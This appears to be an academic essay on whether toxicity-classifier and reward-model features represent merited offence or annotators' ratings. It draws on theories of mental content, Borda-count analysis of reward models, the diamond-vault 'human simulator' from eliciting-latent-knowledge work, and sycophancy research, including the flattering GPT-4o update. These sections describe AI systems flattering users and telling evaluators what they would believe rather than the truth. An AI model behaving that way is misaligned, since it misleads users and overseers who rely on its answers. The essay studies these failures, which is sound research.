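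Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that isms depend on stereotypes, which belong to a culture rather than to an individual. Researchers can catalogue a society's gender stereotypes, including ones that many of its members reject. Whether a remark contains such a stereotype is therefore a matter of fact, relative to a time and place, but only the person hearing it knows how much it offends them. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that hate and offence are different. Whether a remark is hateful has a right answer even when annotators disagree about it. They may be reporting different degrees of offence, or some of them may be unable to recognise the prejudice.

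The conclusion seems correct. The coded insult is hateful even if it offends nobody, and elbows on the table may offend a guest even though nobody has expressed hate. But containing a stereotype is not a good test for hate. A sociologist who quotes a stereotype to refute it isn't being hateful. And one of the posts in the 2021 study said that the writer didn't like black doctors, which is prejudiced but doesn't state a stereotype.

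The argument also leaves out merited offence. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe offensiveness as moral outrage or disgust, which are feelings in the annotator. The cruel town's jokes merit offence even though nobody there is offended, and they would merit it even without a stereotype about people who stammer. Evidence that feelings of offence vary between individuals doesn't show that what merits offence also varies between them.

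We can partly test the argument with the 2021 study, which asked annotators to rate how racist each post was as well as how offensive. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.31 on posts that contained only swearing and 0.80 on the anti-Black posts. So annotators do distinguish racism from offensiveness when the post gives them reason to. But their racist beliefs correlated slightly more strongly with their ratings of racism (−0.57) than with their ratings of offensiveness (−0.51). We might expect the reverse if offence is personal and racism is a matter of fact.

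Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that people with racist beliefs are bad at recognising racism, or unwilling to admit that a remark they agree with is racist. That is plausible, but to avoid circular reasoning they need another way to identify competent annotators. They suggest recruiting people with experience of the prejudice in question. However, Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated the anti-Black posts. These posts may have been too easy to test the suggestion, because the researchers had selected ones on which three research assistants agreed. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite another study, in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism.

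They also accept that the boundaries of an ism are fuzzy, and that researchers have to negotiate them with the affected communities. So in borderline cases, the annotators' role may change from evidence to authority, in Coyne's terms, because they help decide what will count as racist instead of detecting a fact that is already there.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Reward models learn only which reply annotators prefer, not how strongly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, which is anything that influences annotators' comparisons but that the model can't see, such as who the annotator is or which instruction they were following. If some annotators report their own reactions while others predict the public's, that difference is also hidden context.

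A reward model trained in the usual way provably ranks replies by their Borda count, not by how much people like them on average. A reply's Borda count is how often annotators prefer it, on average, to the other replies. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival below them.

The reason is visible in the loss. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer reply a to reply b, and let r(a) be the score of a. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when, for each reply a,

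sum over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it faces each other reply once, and the right side is the average number it actually gets. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted wins, so replies with more actual wins must receive higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score.

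Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the possible replies are a cruel joke, a mild joke and a refusal. A 60% majority finds the cruel joke a little funnier than the mild one. The cruel joke targets the other 40% and is very hurtful to them. The utilities, which measure how good or bad each reply is for each group, are invented.

| Reply | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Borda count | Reward score |
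|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel joke | 2 | −10 | −2.8 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Mild joke | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The cruel joke wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other replies, so its Borda count is 0.6. The mild joke wins 40% of the time against the cruel joke and always beats the refusal, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores the cruel joke well above the refusal, although the cruel joke has by far the worst average utility. Every comparison would have come out the same way if the cruel joke's targets had only slightly disliked it, with a utility of −0.1 instead of −10, so no method of fitting scores to these comparisons alone could recover how badly the joke hurts them.

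The model doesn't follow the majority either. Most annotators prefer the cruel joke to each of the other replies, but the mild joke gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda counts, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer the mild joke to the cruel one, but only 40% do. With two replies, a reward model can match the preferences exactly, but with three or more, there may be no set of scores that fits them all.

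The ranking also depends on which replies the developers include. If annotators had compared only the two jokes, the cruel one would have scored 0.41 higher. Adding the refusal reverses their order, even though no annotator ranks it first and no annotator's preferences change.

Annotators can exploit this. If the 60% pretended to prefer the refusal to the mild joke, the Borda counts would be 0.6 for the cruel joke, 0.5 for the refusal and 0.4 for the mild joke, so their favourite would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A comparison made to change the ranking records neither the annotator's reaction nor their view about merit.

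As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one experiment, they combined comparisons by annotators judging helpfulness with comparisons by annotators judging harmlessness. The range tended to be wide for replies on which the two goals conflicted. Lowering the scores of these replies made the reward model much less likely to prefer replies in which a chatbot had been tricked into helping with a harmful request. A wide range shows that the comparisons conflict but not why, since noise, missing knowledge and different standards can all produce one.

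## What determines what a feature represents

A feature varies with many things, and a theory of content explains which of them the feature represents. Philosophers developed most of these theories for brains, and some have recently applied them to neural networks.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a representation's content, what it represents, from its vehicle, the internal signal or aspect of activity that carries that content. A direction inside a toxicity classifier could be a vehicle. Researchers can find and exactly measure this direction without knowing what it represents.

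### Information and the disjunction problem

Perhaps a state represents whatever it carries information about. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. On looser definitions, the state only has to make it more likely. An invented example has a hundred comments and a feature that is either on or off.

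| Type of comment | Number | Feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Merits offence, and annotators call it offensive | 40 | 40 |
| Merits offence, but annotators call it harmless | 10 | 5 |
| Merits no offence, but annotators call it offensive | 10 | 5 |
| Merits no offence, and annotators call it harmless | 40 | 0 |

The feature is on for 50 comments. Of these, 45 merit offence, and annotators call 45 offensive. Learning that the feature is on therefore raises the probability that a comment merits offence from 50% to 90%, and does the same for the probability that annotators call it offensive. The feature carries as much information about merit as about ratings. It probably also carries information about vocabulary, because insults tend to contain certain words, and about topic, if people insult each other more over politics than over gardening.

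Even if a feature correlated more strongly with offensiveness than with annotators' reactions, or the reverse, that wouldn't settle which one it represents. A smoke alarm in a student kitchen may go off more often for burnt toast than for fires, but it is still a false alarm when toast sets it off.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar point about the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large AI models come to resemble each other internally because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence is that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, which doesn't show what their internal states represent. Two toxicity classifiers might treat the same comments as similar because both detect contempt, or because both learned from annotators who didn't know the commenters' dialect. They also cite a study by Gröger and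 colleagues, in which correcting for chance correlations, which become more common as models grow, removed many of the reported similarities.

If a representation is about whatever it carries information about, it also can't be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. If her belief is about whatever causes it, then it is about cats or small foxes, and she is right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because each mistaken cause is added to the content with an "or".

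Suppose our feature activates on the friendly greeting. If its content includes everything that activates it, it means "offensive or thought to be offensive", and it is right about the greeting. But the feature doesn't activate on the coded insult, which is offensive, so we would have to revise its content to "offensive or thought to be offensive, but not if it's in code". If we kept adding clauses like this, the feature would never be wrong.

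Banning contents that contain an "or" would not settle whether the feature represents offensiveness or annotators' ratings. The ban would exclude the clumsy contents, but it would still allow "called offensive by these annotators", which also makes the feature correct about both comments.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains Fodor's own solution, in which some of the connections between a thought and its causes depend on others. A painted mule can make you think "zebra", but only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras and applying it to the mule is a mistake. Similarly, the feature represents merited offence if harmless comments activate it only because offensive ones do, and it represents ratings if offensive comments activate it only because annotators call them offensive. If the annotators had flagged only recipes, the feature would presumably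 respond to recipes, which favours ratings. However, that is a fact about how the network was trained, and Fodor's condition concerns the connections that hold now.

### Counting as a representation at all

Some states carry information without representing anything. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of it. A theory of content therefore also has to explain what makes a state a representation.

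Most philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes this among its conditions for representation and discusses a network that judges whether two shapes are the same. Suppose a simple circuit diagram describes almost perfectly how the network works, but for a few pairs the relevant part treats different shapes as the same. It is natural to say that this part misrepresents the shapes, and the mistake may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

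The rest of the system must also use the state. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small separate model trained to detect some property from a network's activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. But a probe could in principle have inferred the board from traces of the moves, even if the model never did. So the researchers edited the activity that the probes relied on, and the model's predictions changed to match the edited board.

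A feature in a toxicity classifier should pass the same test: the score should go up when researchers increase the feature's activation without changing the text. Some directions might fail. For example, a classifier built from a large language model could have a direction, left over from earlier training, that separates coded insults from ordinary complaints but has no effect on the score.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four standards for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. A feature could fall short of belief and still represent something, as the early stages of vision do. But even a feature that clearly affects the score could represent either ratings or merit, since we would expect both to raise the score.

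### Why the rating gets in the way

In later work, Dretske allowed for error by appealing to functions. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can fail to perform that function, as a heart can fail to pump blood. The function comes from evolution or learning, which kept the state because it indicated something useful. Theories that explain content by functions are called teleological, or teleosemantic.

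Training a network seems similar enough to evolution to count as a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training keeps weights that lower the loss, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and changes to weights aren't, because both processes give us a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

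The feature would then represent ratings if training kept it because it indicated ratings, and merited offence if training kept it because it indicated merited offence. But both may be true. Dretske noticed this difficulty in certain ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards instead, where the oxygen kills them. We could say that their magnets have failed to indicate where the low-oxygen mud is, or that they have correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured the magnets for indicating both, because they indicate the mud by indicating the field.

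The magnetic field is proximal, meaning nearer to the bacterium in the causal chain, and the mud is distal, meaning farther away. In training, the chain runs from a remark's offensiveness to an annotator's reaction, the rating, the loss and finally the weights. So the rating is proximal and the offensiveness is distal. A feature that indicates offensiveness lowers the loss only if it helps predict ratings.

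The causal chain is different when the trained classifier reads a new comment. The comment's words affect the feature, but no rating of the comment can, because nobody has rated it yet. Any later rating would be another effect of the same words. Wording is therefore a third candidate for what the feature represents, and when the classifier is in use, wording is causally closer to the feature than offensiveness or annotators' reactions are.

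Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distal condition if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. For example, suppose a classifier learns that "cosmopolitan" can be an insult, then learns the term that replaces it, and so on. No fixed list of words covers everything the feature could come to detect, which counts against the view that it represents wording. But if the classifier learns each new term from ratings, the terms also have ratings in common. Dretske's suggestion therefore doesn't help decide whether the feature represents ratings or merit, and philosophers disagree about whether it works even for animals.

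### The frog and the fly

A frog will snap at any small, dark, moving object. The object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet on a string. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog's detector misrepresents the pellet.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, one part of a system produces a representation and another part, the consumer, acts on it. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that made past consumers successful. The frog's tongue and muscles have the job of feeding it, and in the past they succeeded when there was food in front of the frog. So on her theory, the frog's detector represents frog food.

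In a classifier, the feature's consumer is the rest of the network, which uses the feature to compute a score. If the consumer's job is to produce scores that match the labels, it succeeded in training when the feature corresponded to what annotators would say. In that case, the feature represents ratings, and a low value for a coded insult correctly indicates that annotators will miss the insult.

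On Millikan's theory, the feature represents merit only if the consumer's success depended on merit. This could happen if developers tested many versions of the classifier and kept only those that caught insults their annotators had missed. It could also happen if the consumer is a person, since Millikan's consumers can be whole animals, such as beavers that dive for cover when another beaver splashes its tail. A moderator who acts on the score might count if the classifier and the moderator adapted to each other because this kept offensive comments off the site. A low value for the coded insult would then be an error.

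Karen Neander thinks the frog's detector represents the pellet correctly. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. If the system was also selected to respond to something more proximal, such as the light a fly reflects, this must have been a means of responding to the fly and not the other way round. A frog's eyes can't react to how nutritious something is, so they can't have been selected to. They react to things that are small, dark and moving, and that is what the detector represents. The detector can still misrepresent things, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand.

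Neander meant this as a theory of perception, but it can also be applied to classifiers. The feature doesn't respond to ratings, because the comment has none when the classifier reads it. It might represent only the presence of abusive words. In that case, its high value for the greeting, which contains the n-word, and its low value for the coded insult, which contains no abusive words, are both correct. To represent merited offence, the feature would have to respond to merit itself, or to something that makes a remark merit offence, such as contempt. Training must also have selected it for that response, with its reactions to particular words serving as a means. If both conditions were met, the low value for the coded insult would be an error.

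Ratings might again be a candidate for what the feature represents if we dropped the requirement that a feature respond causally to what it represents. One of Neander's critics argues that people judge distance from visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. Similarly, a comment's words correlate with its future rating but aren't caused by it.

Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimus that like the colour red, which leads them up a hill every day and away from their predators, the snorfs. On Millikan's theory, their internal state represents a place without snorfs, even though they may never have seen one. But if we plant a red flag among the snorfs, the kimus will run towards them. A classifier that labels a friendly greeting offensive because of one word seems to behave similarly. Knowing that it responds to the word is more useful for predicting its next mistake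 than knowing that its training rewarded it for matching annotators. But we need to know about the training to explain why the feature exists.

### What explains success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, agrees with Millikan that the frog's detector represents something like a fly, but gives a more precise reason. Shea first identifies the system's tasks, which are outcomes it produces in a range of circumstances and which evolution, learning or its own survival has reinforced. A designer can also give a system a task. Shea then looks for the correlations that explain how the system succeeds at its tasks.

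Shea holds that a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains the system's success, as part of the procedure by which the system performs its task. The frog's detector correlates with both nutritious flying things and small dark things. The first correlation directly explains why frogs survive, while the second explains it only if we add that small dark things are usually nutritious.

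If a classifier's task is to match ratings, a feature's correlation with ratings directly explains the classifier's success. The feature's correlation with whether remarks merit offence explains that success only when combined with the fact that annotators usually call offensive remarks offensive. If the task is to find remarks that merit offence, the second correlation explains success directly, and the first helps only if annotators are usually right.

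Shea also offers a test: strengthen or weaken each correlation and see which change affects success the most. In the example of the hundred comments, the feature matches the ratings for 90 comments and matches merit for 90. If we alter it to match the ratings exactly, its performance at matching ratings rises from 90 to 100, but its performance at matching merit falls from 90 to 80. If we alter it to match merit exactly, the reverse happens. So we have to decide which of these is the task before we can use the test to find which correlation matters.

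A system's task doesn't always determine what its parts represent. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Humans evolved through selection for reproduction, yet we track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. A classifier could likewise track contempt because doing so helps it predict ratings.

In the imaginary network with two directions, one for contempt and one for the pool's misjudgments, the output for the coded insult is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, where 0.9 is the contempt value and −0.8 the correction. To apply Shea's test to the contempt direction alone, we change its value to match the rating. The network then computes 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, which makes no sense as a rating. The network predicts ratings well only if this direction matches contempt. So on Shea's theory the direction represents contempt,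 even though the network's task is to predict ratings. If its value stayed low for some new coded insult, that would be an error.

This network also fits Shea's preference for assigning different contents to parts of a system that perform different functions. However, representing contempt is not the same as representing merited offence, because some contempt, such as a historian's scorn for a war criminal, doesn't merit offence.

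### Matching a structure

A map represents a city partly because distances on the map correspond to distances in the city. Structural theories explain some or all mental content in this way. Rats have place cells, each of which is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The cells therefore form a kind of map, and according to several models, rats use it to plan routes.

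The order of comments along a direction in a classifier might mirror an order outside it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are extremely common. For example, patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids. A match gives content to a state only if the system exploits the match, meaning that later processing responds to the internal relations and that success depends on how well they mirror the external ones.

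Williams finds some evidence of the first condition in language models. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, it did so partly by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity. When researchers added the same list while the model was dealing with other countries, this often pushed it towards their capitals, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases.

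The second condition is harder to check because two outside structures may resemble each other. For offensiveness, the candidates are a ranking of the comments by how the pool would rate them and a ranking by how much offence they merit. The two mostly agree, but the first pool rates the greeting above the coded insult, even though the insult merits more offence. Whether the feature represents ratings or merited offence depends on which ranking the network succeeds by matching. Because the rankings differ, researchers could rearrange the network's internal states to fit each one and see which improves performance more.

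Williams proposes this experiment for geography. In the closest existing study, Chen and colleagues shifted two language models' internal states away from the true coordinates of cities, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare this effect with the effect of shifts relative to how people use city names in text.

As with Shea's test, we need to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to predict what people write. Low scores for the coded insult are similar, since almost nobody in that example knows what the word means.

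Williams identifies a model's task from its training history. If a model has only been trained to predict text, that is its task. Williams argues that human feedback changes the task, because it rewards answers for being appropriate and true, and notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that such training steers models towards representing human beliefs, as annotations express them. Williams's claim needs some qualification, because if no annotator notices the coded insult, its offensiveness can't affect the feedback on it.

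### Content without a history

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy would talk as Davidson did, but according to most teleological theories its thoughts would be about nothing, because they have no history of selection. Many people find this absurd. If a similar accident on a computer produced an exact copy of a trained classifier, the copy would give every comment the same score as the original, but on these theories its features would represent nothing. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts that Davidson's copy would represent nothing at first, but thinks it would acquire content as it began to learn from feedback.

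*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a theory of function in which training history is irrelevant. In this theory, AI systems are artifacts, so a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it for. A component's function is what it contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that could withstand seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals formed plate-like structures that resist fracture. Forming those structures was the minerals' function, although no Roman knew the minerals existed.

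On this theory, a feature represents merited offence if people use the classifier to find comments that merit offence and the feature helps by carrying information about merit, but it represents ratings if people use the classifier to predict reactions and the feature helps by carrying information about those. Suppose a moderator downloads a classifier to remove hateful posts, and a pollster downloads the same one to estimate public opinion. If the feature stays low for the coded insult, the low value may be an error in the moderator's copy but correct in the pollster's.

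That sounds odd, but it fits the reasons people study networks. A moderator who asks what went wrong usually means wrong for moderation, not wrong by the standards of training. Still, wanting a feature to represent offensiveness isn't enough to make it do so. If the feature helps the moderator only by detecting abusive words, then that may be its whole function, and a low activation for the coded insult would be correct.

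### Content that isn't settled

There may be no fact about which of these contents a feature has. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) calls the contents that a theory allows for one state its content candidates, and argues that teleological theories can accept more than one. The candidates are still limited. On a crude causal theory, the thought that your mother is tall might be about her height or about the Christmas visit that prompted the thought, but not about the first man on the moon. Similarly, a feature in a toxicity classifier might be indeterminate between merited offence, ratings and abusive wording, but it doesn't represent something unrelated, such as food prices.

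Artiga, by contrast, argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing theories fail to solve the problem, and develops a version of teleosemantics, based on explanation, that is meant to solve it. Shea takes a middle position. A system as simple as the frog's detector gives us no reason to choose between "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object", but systems with more parts should have more definite contents, because our interpretation of each part has to make sense alongside the others. In the network with two directions, we can't take the contempt direction to represent ratings, because the correction would then make no sense. A network with a single direction constrains our interpretation much less.

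For the 80 comments on which merit and ratings agree, it doesn't matter which reading we choose, because both give the same verdict on whether the feature is right. But if both readings are candidates for the feature's content, a low value for the coded insult is an error on one and accurate on the other, so it is neither definitely right nor definitely wrong. Learning more about that comment wouldn't settle the matter. Retraining the classifier might, if developers rewarded it for catching insults that its annotators had missed. Its success would then depend on more than matching the annotators, so it would be easier to call a low value for the next coded insult a mistake.

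## The argument that the features represent annotators' reactions

If a classifier succeeds by matching its annotators' ratings, we might conclude that its features represent those ratings, mistakes included. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training adjusts a feature according to how well it helps to predict ratings.
2. A feature represents whatever training selected it to track.
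3. Where ratings and merit diverge, training rewards agreement with the ratings.
4. So the feature represents annotators' reactions, not merited offence.

If the argument works, the feature's high value for the friendly comment and its low value for the coded insult are both correct.

However, the argument draws a conclusion about reactions from premises about ratings, which show at most that a feature represents ratings. The annotators who flagged the soup recipe to earn a bonus had no reaction to it, but training would still reward a high score for the soup. A feature represents reactions as well only if annotators use their ratings to report their reactions.

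### What training adjusts

The first premise follows from the mathematics of training. Suppose a feature has the value f, and the last step multiplies f by a weight w, adds the contributions of other features and applies the sigmoid to get the score q. If a fraction p of the pool would call the comment offensive, the slope of the average cross-entropy loss as f changes is

(q − p) × w

When w is positive, training lowers f if the score is above p and raises it if the score is below p. The formula has no term for whether the comment merits offence, so this can affect the adjustment only by affecting p.

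But training adjusts the network based on the error in the score, not the gap between the feature and the rating. In the imaginary network with two directions, the final score for the coded insult matches the ratings even though the contempt direction doesn't, so training doesn't change the contempt direction. A feature can differ from the ratings indefinitely without adding to the error if another feature makes up the difference.

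The premise also leaves out part of the history of a classifier built from a language model. Many of its features formed earlier, while the model was learning to predict text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies teleological theories to both stages of training. It concludes that features from the first stage represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning, the later stage, redirects them towards human beliefs as people express them in text and annotations. It reaches this conclusion because teleological theories require a state to have the right history of selection, and language models have difficulty meeting this requirement for contents about the world itself.

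Beliefs are not quite reactions either, since an annotator who has seen the coded insult too often to be bothered by it still believes it is offensive. The paper also argues, at least about understanding, that a model can be competent about the world without representing it. If that is right, a classifier could handle most comments well without any features that represent merited offence.

### Helping and tracking

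The argument wrongly assumes that if training keeps a feature because it helps predict ratings, training has selected it to track ratings. A feature that tracks temperature may help a network predict ice-cream sales without representing sales, and a feature that tracks contempt could help predict ratings in the same way.

The argument is stronger for features close to the output. If a single direction carries the score and the last step outputs its value, the direction can improve the network's predictions only by matching the ratings. Reward models and small classifiers may well have such a direction. So the argument could hold for only some of a network's features, and we have to know what a feature contributes to the output before we can apply the argument to it.

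Even for the score direction, the argument may prove too much. Training rewards agreement with the label in the data file, which is not always the rating the annotator gave. If faulty software recorded every comment containing an emoji as offensive, the network would learn to give those comments high scores. By the argument's reasoning, the feature would then represent recorded labels, and its high value for a harmless comment with an emoji would be correct. A defender can accept this, or reply that the software was supposed to record ratings and that the feature inherits its mistake. But someone who thinks annotators were supposed to detect merited offence can likewise say that the feature inherits the annotators' mistakes.

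### Borrowed connections

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have internal states that are about the world. Their most direct argument is that developers fine-tune chatbots to meet norms such as factual accuracy, so training selects states for more than producing likely text. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) objects that this selection works through raters. A frog whose prey detector misfires goes hungry, so the world that the detector represents also selects it. A rater, by contrast, judges a chatbot's reply against beliefs formed through their own experience, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu writes that the model "borrows its world-connection" from the raters.

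Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their language soon adapts, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Similarly, when antisemites replace "cosmopolitan" with a new code word, a toxicity classifier's scores won't change until the new usage appears in its training data.

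Cojocariu concludes that a model's states don't make contact with the world at all. This supports the argument for reactions less than it may seem to, because annotators' reactions are also part of the world. The model's only contact with those reactions is through the ratings annotators produced. If indirect contact is too little for representing merited offence, it should also be too little for representing reactions.

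The contrast with the frog is also weaker for comments than for Cojocariu's main example, fire. The frog's detector stops responding if the fly goes away, whereas no fire ever reaches a language model. But a comment is text, so the classifier reads the comment itself, and its score may well fall if we delete the insult. The classifier takes its standard for scoring the comment from its annotators. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the general worry about indirect links to the world by arguing that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, partly from what others tell them. They accept, though, that a language model's complete dependence on such links is a real difference.

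Another candidate comes from Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, which proposes that a language model represents a class of appropriate language that its makers construct, rather than representing the world directly. Our feature would then represent "offensive according to this company's procedure". This can differ from the annotators' ratings because developers choose whom to hire, whose answers to discard and how to combine the rest.

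### Truth and what a person would believe

AI safety researchers have studied a parallel problem about truth. A model trained on people's verdicts about what is true might learn to report either what is true or what a person would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what will happen and what the vault's camera will show. Its reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter by grading its answers.

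Two very different reporters could do well in training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ when a thief has tampered with the camera so well that nobody can tell. If the people marking the answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake. If the markers never make mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, and training could produce either.

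Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn these observations into theorems. The first shows that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system capable enough to do as well as possible in all circumstances will give the answers the evaluator would accept, including the wrong ones. The second concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce a system that imitates this evaluator if the training method doesn't favour one capable system over another. For example, an engineer might label simple programs perfectly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. A model trained on the simple programs could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict.

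A network can learn the mistakes of the annotators who misjudge the friendly comment, because those mistakes can be predicted from the dialect. The first theorem therefore supports the third premise with respect to the score. No real network is as capable as the theorem requires, but training clearly pushes networks toward reproducing these mistakes.

The theorems, though, are about answers, not the features behind them. In the story of the vault, even the human simulator depends on a predictor that had to work out that the thief tampered with the camera in order to predict what the camera would show. So the system gives the answer that people would believe, while some of its internal states track the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the same hypothesis for language models, that internal features follow the truth while the outputs fit what an evaluator can observe.

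There is some indirect evidence that models represent offensiveness separately from annotators' reactions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed is nearly at right angles to a probe for truth. This suggests that the model has separate information about what those people believed and what is true. But a truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, and a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

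The parallel with offensiveness is imperfect, and the difference favours the argument for reactions. The diamond's location affects what the camera shows even if no human ever finds out where it is, so tracking the location helps the predictor. Similarly, somebody who writes about cosmopolitans with hidden contempt is likely to write other things that reveal it, so detecting the contempt helps a model predict text. But it is hard to see how whether a remark merits offence affects text, except through the contempt itself and people noticing it. Tracking merit may therefore add nothing to a model's predictions once it tracks contempt and people's reactions.

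The parallel also depends on a difference between truth and agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) develop a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on the norms the models acquire from human feedback. Under such a theory, the two reporters would differ much less, just as ratings and offensiveness differ less if offensiveness is only a tendency to offend.

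### When approval and merit separate

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users when they shouldn't, is a practical test of the third premise. A sycophantic reply may get approval it doesn't merit.

The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs from a collection of human comparisons differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model then used these descriptions to predict which reply the annotator had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the annotators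 also favoured truthful replies.

They next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments. Across 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

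Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two kinds decreased.

Something similar happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had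 been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the chatbot's memory feature made the problem worse, and that the usual evaluations and small user tests had not flagged it. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't say how much of the effect came from the user ratings.

More recent measurements suggest that annotators' preference for agreement is weaker than these events imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. For three collections of human comparisons, they had an AI grader judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which annotators chose the reply that agreed more with the user's claim, minus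 the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

| Collection | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

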